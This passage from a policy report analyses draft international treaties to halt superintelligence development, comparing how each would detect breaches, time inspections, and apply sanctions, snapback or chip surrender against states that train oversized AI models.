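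The Biological Weapons Convention gives reason to worry about bringing a treaty into force before setting up its inspectorate. The convention took effect without one, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member. In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol with inspections and an organisation to run them. The United States rejected the text in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectorate. Once the rest of a treaty is in force, states with something to hide, or with industrial secrets to protect, have little reason to agree to inspections quickly.

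A short treaty that left the design of an agency for later could take effect while political interest was high, and its first members would learn what monitoring required before they designed the agency. But a single breach might be irreversible, so the treaty needs a body to judge breaches from the start. A simple interim rule, such as one appointing a temporary panel of experts when the treaty takes effect, would have been a useful addition.

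The agency's planned research could create a conflict of interest. Article VI would have it study highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. The agency might therefore be working close to the limit it enforces on others, and it would also have the power to change that limit. A state accused of an oversized training run could reply that the agency was protecting its own lead. Separating the agency's research from its inspections would weaken this defence.

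Until the agency exists, members would have two other options. The first is the yearly conference in Geneva, which reviews the treaty's operation under Article X. It could discuss an accusation, but the draft gives it no voting rule and no power to issue a finding. The second is Article XII, under which states in a dispute are to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice".

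The Charter's list of peaceful means includes mediation, arbitration and courts, but the accused state must agree to the one used. Under this article of the compute-cap draft, Japan could not take China to the International Court of Justice unless China consented, and a state could keep consulting for as long as it liked. The clause follows the wording of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons almost exactly, but omits that treaty's next paragraph, which says a meeting of the members can offer to help, call on the states in dispute to start a settlement procedure of their choice, and recommend a time limit for any procedure they agree on.

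### Decision-makers in the campaign proposals

TAISC would create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission. Scholefield and colleagues report its name and the treaty's thresholds but no procedure for judging a breach. Many cases might be easy to judge, because any developer other than the Joint AI Safety Laboratory would be in breach if it trained a model above 10^23 FLOP. A breach of the absolute limit by the laboratory would be harder to judge, because the laboratory is one of the treaty's own institutions and member states that had funded its work might be reluctant to condemn it.

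In the first phase of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, national regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. These powers are much stronger than any the conditional treaty gives its institutes, but they apply to developers, not governments. The international institutions of the next phase are meant to keep the controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Until those institutions were working, other countries would depend on each regulator's willingness to act against a project its own government supported.

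The agency in PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 would approve training runs and, separately, the release of finished models. Developers would need its approval for models of about 1 billion parameters or more, a thousandth of the size at which PauseAI's ban begins. An unapproved run would be fairly easy to recognise as a violation. PauseAI also warns against relying entirely on evaluations, so its agency could presumably refuse a model that had passed every test. The proposal does not explain how the agency would reach a decision, whether a state could appeal, or who would decide whether a government had ignored a refusal.

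Later versions of PauseAI's proposal concentrate on vetoes. In February 2025 PauseAI wanted a treaty-making process "impervious to vetoes by any single country", but considered both the United States and China crucial. Since a treaty binds only the states that accept it, either could still block an effective agreement by staying out. By April 2026 PauseAI had added that a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe, and could object to the values or instructions its makers had given it. The quoted passage gives no minimum size for the coalition. Such a veto would give smaller countries a say over finished systems, but would not help them detect one that a rival had trained in secret.

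Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a broader plan for governing AI, separates roles more clearly. It suggests a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. An accused state would then be more likely to be heard by someone who had neither accused it nor gathered the evidence. Each of these suggested institutions would still need members, powers and voting rules.

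China might accept a new organisation more readily than a network modelled on Western institutes. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international AI institution in July 2025. The post argues for a treaty-based body that would monitor compliance. But China proposed an organisation for cooperation, and accepting its verdict on a Chinese laboratory would be a much bigger step. Washington might also distrust a body that Beijing had designed.

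The campaign texts of 2026 give more detail on what to forbid than on who should judge a breach. ControlAI wants the Canadian government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Even if every government agreed, they could still dispute whether a particular model was that kind of AI.

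Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), a declaration for the public to sign, would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. It calls for independent oversight with real authority to prohibit highly autonomous systems. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists have reached a consensus, so governments that disagreed about resuming development could each cite the experts who supported their position.

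## How long a finding takes and how fast a breach can move

A breach finding is most useful if it comes while other states can still stop the forbidden training. Of the seven proposals, only the two MIRI drafts set deadlines for handling an accusation, and they set none for what happens after inspectors enter the site.

### From a complaint to an inspection

Article XI of both drafts gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 5 days to explain itself. Once the council calls for an inspection, Article X gives the state 24 hours to admit the inspectors. The table applies these limits to an imaginary complaint made at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, assuming the accused state uses all the time it has and the council acts at once.

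| Step | Deadline | If the 5 days run from the complaint | If they run from the acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused acknowledges | 36 hours | End of Tuesday, March 2 | End of Tuesday, March 2 |
| Accused explains | 5 days | Noon, Saturday, March 6 | End of Sunday, March 7 |
| Council calls for an inspection | None | Noon, Saturday, March 6, at best | End of Sunday, March 7, at best |
| Inspectors enter | 24 hours | Noon, Sunday, March 7 | End of Monday, March 8 |
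| Inspectors report | None | Open | Open |
| Council rules | None | Open | Open |
| Penalty begins | None | Open | Open |

The drafts do not specify when the 5 days for an answer begin, so inspectors could enter after either 6 or 7.5 days, depending on the reading. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by requiring an answer within 10 days "after the request". Scher and colleagues halved that period because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long. An accuser that skipped the complaint and went straight to the council could have inspectors enter one day after the council agreed.

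MIRI's limit for admitting inspectors is also much shorter than the convention's, which allows up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country. But the convention also sets time limits for the later steps. An inspection can last at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it, a preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the inspectors' return, and the final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. The MIRI drafts could have adopted similar limits, shortened if necessary.

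Without a deadline, a ruling can take years. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed much of its account the following year. The agency's board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, largely because European governments were trying to negotiate a settlement. Members of an AI council might have equally good diplomatic reasons to delay a vote.

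The September draft has one more time limit, but it probably covers only technical changes to the treaty's limits, not breach findings. Under Article III, the council should decide "matters of substance" by consensus where possible, and must vote if it has not reached consensus after 24 hours. A breach finding is surely a matter of substance, but the vote is on whether to "accept the changes", and the rule comes straight after one on emergency changes to the training thresholds, the size of a covered chip cluster and the limits on research. Applying the rule to breach findings could also do harm, since members might have to vote before the inspectors had reported. The November draft omits the rule.

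### Emergency plans in the compute-cap draft

Miotti's compute-cap draft sets no deadline for judging a breach, but its Article IV requires each state to test its emergency plans for stopping a forbidden run. Such tests are useful because a government that has practised a shutdown is less likely to spend the first day of a real one working out whom to call. The MIRI drafts don't require them.

The article requires the plans to be tested at "regular intervals" but doesn't say how long those intervals can be, so a government that ran a drill once a decade would comply. The article also relies on each state to act against projects on its own territory, and would do little about a project the government itself was running.

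### How much training fits into five days

Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below top speed. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second (100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4). They cross the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours and reach 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 5 days. MIRI's own calculations use a rate 2.5 times as fast, so the table gives figures for both rates.

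| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% | Time at MIRI's faster rate | FLOP after 5 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.2 days | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.7 × 10^26 |

Suppose a government openly lets a company start a forbidden run on 100,000 chips. The run could be at five times the limit 36 hours later, when the government has to acknowledge a complaint. No deadline measured in days can prevent such an open breach. Preventing it would require the inspectors and monitoring equipment already at the site, and limits on the connections between chips, which would force the operator to rewire the site before training at full speed.

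A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is slow enough for the timetable to work if the accuser complains early. At the 40% rate, inspectors would arrive before the run reached 10^24 FLOP if the accuser complained within the first three weeks. At MIRI's faster rate, the accuser would have about four days to complain. The timetable is too slow if the cluster is giving an existing model further training, because the limit is then 10^23 FLOP and 1,000 chips would reach it in about three days, before the accused had to explain itself.

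The bigger difficulty with hidden clusters is finding them. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so a cluster of 1,000 would be less than one part in 15,000 of the total. An accuser that found one would rarely know when the training had begun. The treaty counts time from the complaint, when the run might already be four weeks old.

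Open breaches are getting faster as data centres grow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimates that the largest site had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. The largest site's computing power has doubled roughly every seven months, and Epoch projected 1.1 million for July 2026. The largest site by electrical power in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and a site may not use all its chips for one training run.

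Training runs may soon use even more chips than these sites hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if trends hold, the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of top speed, that run would cross the compute-cap draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes, so the draft's emergency plans would need to be largely automatic. If officials took an hour to stop a run after it crossed the limit, a run on 100,000 chips would end up 14% over, and a run on a million chips would reach more than twice the limit.

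The riskiest period might be the treaty's first four months. The MIRI drafts ban large runs from the first day but give states 120 days to declare their chips and move them into monitored facilities. In that time 100,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 400 times the limit. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which states would have to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30. They worry that staging would give states more chances to hide chips. That seems a reason to keep the early deadline for the largest sites, which are hard to hide, and set a single deadline for the rest.

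### Estimates of breakout time

A model can exceed a treaty limit without being dangerous, as many existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP do. The danger depends more on breakout time, which Scher and colleagues define as the time a group takes to create a superintelligence once it starts trying.

They don't estimate how long a breach would take in a world that still has AI chips, but they concede that a country might succeed quickly and leave others little time to stop it. They estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more. They still prefer to keep the chips, because people could go on using existing AI and because they expect good monitoring to make up for the shorter warning.

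A state that has chips but no large data centre would need to build one before training. Finke cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around 4 months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12. Other states could probably spot construction on that scale by satellite, so they would have months to complain before training began. They would get no such warning if the state already had a large data centre.

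The most detailed estimate comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause agreed between two rival countries. It estimates how long the trailing country, if it secretly resumed development, would need to catch up with the paused leader. This is a narrower measure than breakout. The trailing country advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. In the simplest version, the trailing country's own research closes an amount *a* of the gap each month and copying closes a share *d* of whatever remains, so a gap of *G* takes ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d* months to close.

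In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because copying supplies most of its early progress. That time shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply, because both keep accumulating chips. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time, so a detection system that takes ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months from the start.

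Gan's model can also be used to work out how good detection must be. If discoveries come at random, the chance that a secret project goes unnoticed falls exponentially with time. Gan finds that a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because it makes cheating not worth the risk. But a state that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Governments that thought a single success could kill everyone would want that chance to be much lower. The table shows how quickly they would have to find a secret project, on average, to hold its chance of success to 5%.

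| Situation in Gan's example | Time to catch up | Average time to detection for a 5% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 4.0 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 2.9 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 1.9 months |
| Start of the pause, equal computing power | 4.4 months | 1.5 months |

The last column is the catch-up time divided by the natural logarithm of 20, and it assumes an instant response. A council that took a month to rule would use up part of the catch-up time, so detection would have to be even faster. Against these figures, the 5 days allowed for an explanation matter little, much less than the lack of a deadline for the ruling.

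Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they do not transfer directly to the MIRI drafts. In the example, development pauses once AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. Article VI of the November draft would let the council cap yearly chip production to prevent a rapid breakout, and a cap would slow the shrinkage. The September draft has no such provision.

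In Gan's model, the honest country responds to a breach by restarting its own development, and the time this takes depends on how the treaty works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers treaties that build their limits into the chips. A state could secretly prepare a way around those limits, while its rival would need time after discovering the breach to unlock its own chips. The paper concludes that a treaty based on verification would probably be more stable, because a state that cheated would gain less of a lead. Under the MIRI drafts, however, restarting would itself be a breach, and the other members are supposed to stop the cheating state instead.

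### Stopping the work before a ruling

Since a ruling may come late, the power to stop work in the meantime could matter more than the ruling. Article IV.2(e) of the November draft lets the technical body order a pause in a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The September draft gives it the same power. The order needs no prior council vote and lasts until the technical body considers the run safe, although in the November draft either the United States or China can veto the order.

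The power to pause a run depends on what the model can do, not on whether anyone has broken the treaty. If a monitored run looked likely to exceed its declared size but the model seemed harmless, the treaty paragraph would not clearly allow a pause. It also sets no deadline for the operator to comply.

Article IV.2(g), which requires a state to halt an oversized run, partly fills the gap. In the November draft, this duty applies whether the state learns of the run through its own checks "or otherwise", so a convincing foreign complaint might oblige a government to stop the run without waiting for the 5 days to pass. But a government that denied the run existed could claim that it had discovered nothing.

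The technical body can also have unverifiable chips switched off without a ruling. But these powers would be hard to use against a hidden cluster, since the technical body would first have to know where the cluster was and the accused state would have to cooperate.

During the 24-hour wait for an inspection, officials can protect physical evidence by watching the site and searching anyone who leaves, but the chips can keep running. In that time, 100,000 chips could add 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit. The finished model could also be sent elsewhere over a network connection. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8-bit precision takes up about a terabyte, which would take about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. The article does not allow officials to cut the connection.

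Officials might also struggle to reach the site in time. Article V suggests placing declared facilities within 12 hours of an international airport, but a state hiding a cluster would have no reason to follow that advice.

A simple improvement would be to require a suspected site to stop all AI work and close its outside connections as soon as the council called for an inspection. The main objection is the cost to innocent operators. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. That is a lot for a false alarm, but little compared with the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. An interrupted training run can also resume from its last saved copy. A hospital or bank that relied on the same chips would be harder to compensate, so the rule would need to let essential services keep running under supervision.

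### Whether states would wait

MIRI hopes states will wait for rulings before taking Protective Actions, but the notes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security.

This hope is most plausible for a small hidden cluster found early. An accuser that learned of 1,000 chips could reasonably wait a week for inspectors, because a training run on so few chips would be slow and attacking the wrong building would be a serious mistake. It would also gain allies if the inspectors confirmed its claim. The hope is weaker if the accuser does not know how long the chips have been running or suspects that there are other sites.

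For an open breach at a very large site, the case for waiting depends on what the accuser thinks the run could produce. If the accuser expects only another commercial model, it can tolerate a run at several times the limit while diplomats argue. If it fears that the model could start improving AI by itself, even the fastest path to an inspection may seem too slow. Article XII exempts "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" from the requirement to try milder measures first, and almost any large training run could qualify as one.

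Even if a ruling comes quickly, states may not wait for the response that is supposed to follow it. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had other reasons to attack and had prepared well before the vote, so the case does not show that the finding caused the strikes. But if an AI council ruled within a week and then took months to agree on a penalty, states could also act before it decided.

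Some stages of the timetable have no deadline, which makes waiting even harder because a government cannot plan around a ruling with no date. If the ruling were due in ten days, the government could prepare sanctions or move forces in the meantime. A fixed deadline would work best with a pause in training that lasted until the council ruled. The accused state would then lose computing time with every day of delay, which would give it a reason to admit inspectors and press for a quick decision.

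## Sanctions and other penalties short of force

When the Executive Council in the MIRI drafts finds a breach, it can give orders to the state responsible but can only make requests of other states. Article XI.3, nearly identical in both drafts, lists four responses. The council can require extra monitoring or restrictions on AI work, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. It can also issue a reprimand or do nothing.

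### What the council can order

Extra monitoring could mean more inspectors at a data centre. A restriction could bar the state from all training above 10^22 FLOP for a year. The word "require" makes these measures, and the surrender of hardware, binding on the guilty state. Article I of the September draft obliges each Party to carry out the treaty's "obligations, measures, and verification arrangements", so a state that refused an order would probably commit a second breach.

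Under the MIRI drafts, a call for sanctions seems to bind nobody. If the council called for sanctions on Malaysia, Japan could probably go on trading with it as before. Similar words have legal force in the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can "call upon" members to apply sanctions and members must carry out its decisions. The MIRI drafts don't clearly give their council that power over other Parties. They also use "require" for orders to the state in breach, which suggests the drafters meant "call for" to be weaker.

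A recommendation of Protective Actions is also advisory. Article XII already lets a state with credible evidence act without one, so the recommendation would mainly give political cover to a government that wanted to use force.

| Measure | Effect on the guilty state | Effect on other states |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | No new duty | No duty |
| More monitoring or restrictions | Must accept them | No duty |
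| Giving up AI hardware | Must comply | No duty |
| Call for sanctions | Depends on who responds | Free to ignore it |
| Recommendation of Protective Actions | Depends on who responds | Free to ignore it |

The list is open-ended, since the council's actions "may include" these four. The council could perhaps also suspend a state's rights under the treaty, which the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly allows. In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15 to take away Syria's vote and its right to hold office, after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks. Under the November draft this penalty would mean little, and would hurt far less than cutting off a state's supply of AI chips, because most Parties have no vote to lose.

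Scher and colleagues trace Article XI.3 to Article XII of that convention, which they say lets its Executive Council recommend sanctions. But the power to recommend collective measures belongs to the conference of all members. A request for sanctions from a conference of 193 states carries more weight than one from a council of 15, let alone a council of two. The September draft has a conference that could make such requests, but the conference's only role in penalties is to consider what the council reports.

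### The steps before force

Article XII.2 of the MIRI drafts lists measures that should normally come before Protective Actions. Trade restrictions could range from a ban on selling chips to a full embargo. Asset restrictions could freeze the foreign bank accounts of a company or its officials, and visa bans would stop those officials from travelling. The last measure is an appeal to the UN Security Council, which is the only step that could oblige every UN member to join in and the only one that a permanent member could veto.

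The list gives states no new powers, since governments can already impose such measures under their own laws, within the limits of their trade agreements, without a breach finding. Its purpose is to delay force, and it applies only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

Even in slower cases, the delay could be short, because the drafts set no minimum time for sanctions to work and don't specify how many of the steps a state must try. A government could announce a visa ban in the morning and attack a data centre in the evening. It would have trouble reconciling this with the same paragraph's requirement that force be a "last-resort", but it could argue that it had taken a milder step first.

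Under Article XII, parties promise not to answer a measured Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions. The promise doesn't cover retaliation against the milder steps that come before Protective Actions. If the United States froze a country's assets, that country could freeze American assets in return without breaking this promise, but it could not do so if the United States bombed its data centre within the rules of Article XII. A real treaty should protect lawful sanctions from retaliation at least as well as it protects lawful bombing.

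Neither list ties specific breaches to specific penalties. With a fixed scale, governments would know what to expect and would find it harder to treat friends leniently, but a rich state might decide that a forbidden model was worth the stated penalty. Setting only a minimum penalty would avoid much of this problem. For example, any oversized training run could lead to at least a suspension of chip deliveries, and the council could add further penalties.

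### Texts that name no penalty

The other proposals set no known penalties for states. The Existential Risk Observatory came closest to giving a reason for omitting them in 2024, when it relied on the signatories' interest in checking on each other.

Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, points out that security treaties often have no formal means of enforcement, yet states that break them routinely face sanctions or even military attack. States nearly always choose for themselves whether to punish a breach, and Kaplow argues that this discretion probably helps explain why only some violators are punished. Under a halt treaty with no penalties, the United States might overlook an oversized training run in an allied country and sanction the same run in a hostile one. The MIRI drafts would reduce this problem only a little, because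 they leave sanctions voluntary.

Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They state it because they think deterrence works better when states know the consequences, and because a written rule can include safeguards against abuse. Both reasons apply equally to sanctions, which the drafts cover in a few words.

### Do penalties make treaties work?

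The broadest evidence favours penalties, though not strongly. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a study that they and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The researchers collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. They converted each result to a common statistical scale to compare effects on, say, pollution and child labour.

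Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their makers intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. The researchers compared treaties in those five fields with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Only enforcement showed any promise of making treaties more effective.

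This is awkward for the drafts of a halt treaty, which devote far more text to complaints, oversight and transparency than to penalties. A treaty would still need inspections, since nobody can punish a state for a hidden data centre until someone finds it. But monitoring probably achieves little if states caught breaking the treaty face no consequences.

The result may not apply to AI. The study left out treaties between two countries, such as the INF Treaty, which are the closest models for the November draft. Governments may also accept strict penalties mainly in treaties they already plan to obey, in which case the penalties would appear to cause compliance that the governments already intended. Poirier and Hoffman call for more research on when each feature works. They also report that treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to have larger effects, which modestly supports starting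 with the United States and China.

### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on sanctions and describes a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Large studies have found that imposed sanctions change the target's policy in about a quarter of cases. When researchers also count threats of sanctions, targets give way in more than half of cases.

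The gap arises because many governments that would yield to sanctions yield to the threat alone, so those left to punish are mostly the stubborn ones. Sanctioning them can still be worthwhile, because threats would soon stop working if nobody ever carried them out. Felbermayr and colleagues also report that threats work better when the demand is clear and precise. The MIRI drafts would do poorly on this point, because a government planning a forbidden run could read both lists of measures and still not know whether to expect a reprimand or an embargo.

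Sanctions work less well when the target cares greatly about the issue and when the two sides expect further conflict. Both would be true in a dispute between the United States and China over superintelligence. Sanctions by many countries hurt more than sanctions by one, but a single large trading partner can undo much of the damage. China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and about 75% in early 2023, after Europe had largely stopped buying.

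Few companies can make AI chips, so a state under a chip embargo would have more trouble finding new sellers than a sanctioned oil exporter has finding new buyers, provided the main chip-producing countries all joined. But an embargo stops only new deliveries. A state that already had 100,000 chips could keep training on them, perhaps for years, until they wore out.

Sanctions can also be too slow. Those that states imposed in the 2010s and have since lifted lasted 2.7 years on average, and that figure excludes sanctions still in force. In Gan's model of a secret AI project, the cheating country needs 12 months or less to catch up. Sanctions that worked at the usual pace would therefore often succeed only after the project had finished. This makes the threat more valuable than the sanctions themselves, which is another reason to state the penalty in advance.

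Scher and colleagues acknowledge that heavy pressure failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and later tightened them, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

### Snapback, a penalty that a veto cannot stop

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offered a way around the Security Council veto. The Council lifted most of the sanctions it had earlier imposed on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, also set out a procedure for reimposing the sanctions, known as snapback.

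Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, any participating state could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. Unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep sanctions lifted, the earlier sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto only the resolution to keep them lifted, so no veto could prevent their return.

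Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19, four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, short of the nine needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed on September 26, again with four votes. The sanctions returned the following night, about three weeks before the snapback clause would have expired.

Russia and China could not stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but they could make them harder to enforce. Both denied that the sanctions were legally in force, and a year later the UN committee overseeing them was still paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Iran's state broadcaster reported on September 17, 2026, that the two countries had vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions (PressTV, *Russia, China veto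 US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council*, 2026). The United States then sought a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

There is little sign that the sanctions made Iran comply. The threat had some effect, since Iran agreed on terms for renewed inspections during the 30-day period, but it declared that agreement void once the sanctions were back. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. The case is hard to interpret because of the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 and the fighting that followed. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) describes a memorandum of June 14, 2026 that ended over three months of war between the United States and Iran. Iran's actions in those months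 may have had more to do with the war than with the UN.

An AI treaty could adapt the procedure. Iran already had sanctions that could be reimposed, but most members of a halt treaty would start with none, so the drafters would have to write the penalties beforehand. For example, a ban on chip sales to the accused state could begin ten days after inspectors confirmed an oversized training run, unless the council voted to stop it. The ban would bind only the treaty's members. To bind all UN members, the Security Council would have to endorse the arrangement in advance, as it did for Iran, and any permanent member could veto that.

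The delay would also have to be much shorter than 30 days. Running at 40% of top speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a 5 × 10^24 FLOP training run in about 35 hours, and 10,000 could complete it in about two weeks.

Snapback would be hardest to apply to the two founders of the November draft. If penalties began unless both founders agreed to stop them, either could punish the other just by accusing it. Requiring inspectors to confirm the breach would prevent this, but the draft lets the accused founder veto the inspection. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 for Iran, which is not a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Washington and Beijing are much less likely to accept it for themselves. It looks workable for every other Party, and it would stop a founder from shielding a friendly state.

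### A mid-sized Party trains a forbidden model

Suppose Malaysia has joined the treaty and inspectors prove that it trained a model without permission, using 10,000 chips and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That much compute is five times the limit in the MIRI drafts and about what was used to train gpt-oss-120B. The consequences would depend heavily on which treaty text was in force.

| Text | Is the run a breach? | What others could do under the text | Where it stops |
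|---|---|---|---|
| September draft | Yes | A council majority can order monitoring and the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions | Nobody has to join the sanctions |
| November draft | Yes | The same, if the United States and China agree | Either can block it |
| Compute-cap draft | Yes, and so is keeping the model | Report it, consult Malaysia, discuss it at the yearly conference | No agency and no penalty |
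| TAISC | Yes, because only the joint laboratory may train above 10^23 FLOP | No procedure in Scholefield and colleagues' account | At the breach itself |
| PauseAI | Yes, because the agency had not approved it | The agency can refuse to let anyone release the model | No penalty for training it |
| Conditional treaty | Only if Malaysia evaded an audit or ignored a pause | Press Malaysia to enforce its own rules | Malaysia enforces, or nobody does |
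| *A Narrow Path* | Depends on the limits of the moratorium | Malaysia's regulator can shut the developer down | No penalty for the government |

The table covers only what each text provides. Other governments could still impose their own sanctions under any of them, since none of the texts is known to forbid it.

The September draft goes furthest without needing any one country's consent. Eight votes would be enough even with all 15 council members taking part. The council might order Malaysia to accept permanent inspectors and give up the 10,000 chips. If Malaysia obeyed, the case would be nearly settled, but Malaysia would still have the model. Article XI.3 mentions hardware but not trained models, and deleting the model file would prove little because someone may have copied it.

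If Malaysia refused, the council could find another breach and call for sanctions. The United States might then stop selling chips to Malaysia while China kept supplying them, because China would have no clear duty to join the sanctions. The Security Council could respond to an appeal by imposing an embargo that bound every country, but only if no permanent member vetoed it. China might well veto it if it had just declined to impose sanctions.

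Under the November draft, China could have prevented all of this at the start by refusing to agree to a finding. If China did agree, Malaysia would be in a much weaker position than under the September draft, because the two countries that wanted it punished would also be its most important sources of chips and among its largest trading partners. Sanctions by those two alone might be enough.

The compute-cap draft also bans possession, so Malaysia would have to delete the model to comply. But nobody could order it to do so, and it could keep using the model while talks went on.

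## Taking, disabling or destroying AI chips

An order to give up 10,000 chips would do more to stop Malaysia from training another forbidden model than a reprimand or a call for sanctions. Such an order is one of five ways the MIRI drafts allow chips to be put out of use. The drafts don't clearly separate these methods, although they require different levels of proof and put different people in charge.

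### Who can put chips out of use

The table follows the November draft.

| Act | Trigger | Who orders it | Who carries it out | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender (Article XI.3(b)) | Breach finding | Executive Council | The state in breach | The United States or China |
| Power-off (VII.3) | Nobody can verify what the chips are doing | Technical body | Presumably the operator, while inspectors watch | The United States or China, by vetoing the technical body |
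| Remote deactivation (VII.1(d)) | Nobody can verify compliance | Executive Council | The council, through a mechanism on the chips | The United States or China |
| Supervised destruction (V.7) | An owner or state wants to scrap chips | Nobody; the owner or state decides | The owner, by approved methods | The technical body, by withholding approval |
| Seizure (XII.3) | Credible evidence of work towards ASI | The state that seizes them | The same state | Nobody beforehand; the council reviews it later |

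The September draft does not provide for deactivating chips remotely. A majority of its 15-member council can order a country to surrender chips. The treaty's agency can order chips powered off, but a council majority could probably overrule it. Seizure works the same way in both drafts, and the next section covers whether armed seizure would be legal.

Under the November draft, the United States or China can veto any of the five when its own chips are at issue, except seizure by another state, which is also the most dangerous.

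Power-off and remote deactivation have nearly the same trigger, and neither requires a breach finding. The sensible reading is that the technical body tells the operator to switch the chips off, and the council disables them remotely if the operator refuses. The draft doesn't specify this order, or whether remote deactivation is temporary or permanent. Both clauses are in an article about declared sites, so for a hidden cluster the council would have to get the state to hand the chips over, or another state would have to take them.

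A surrender order can cover more than chips, because both drafts define AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. The council could take only the fast connections between groups of chips, which would be a useful penalty for a moderate breach because it would hamper large training runs but let the owner keep running finished models.

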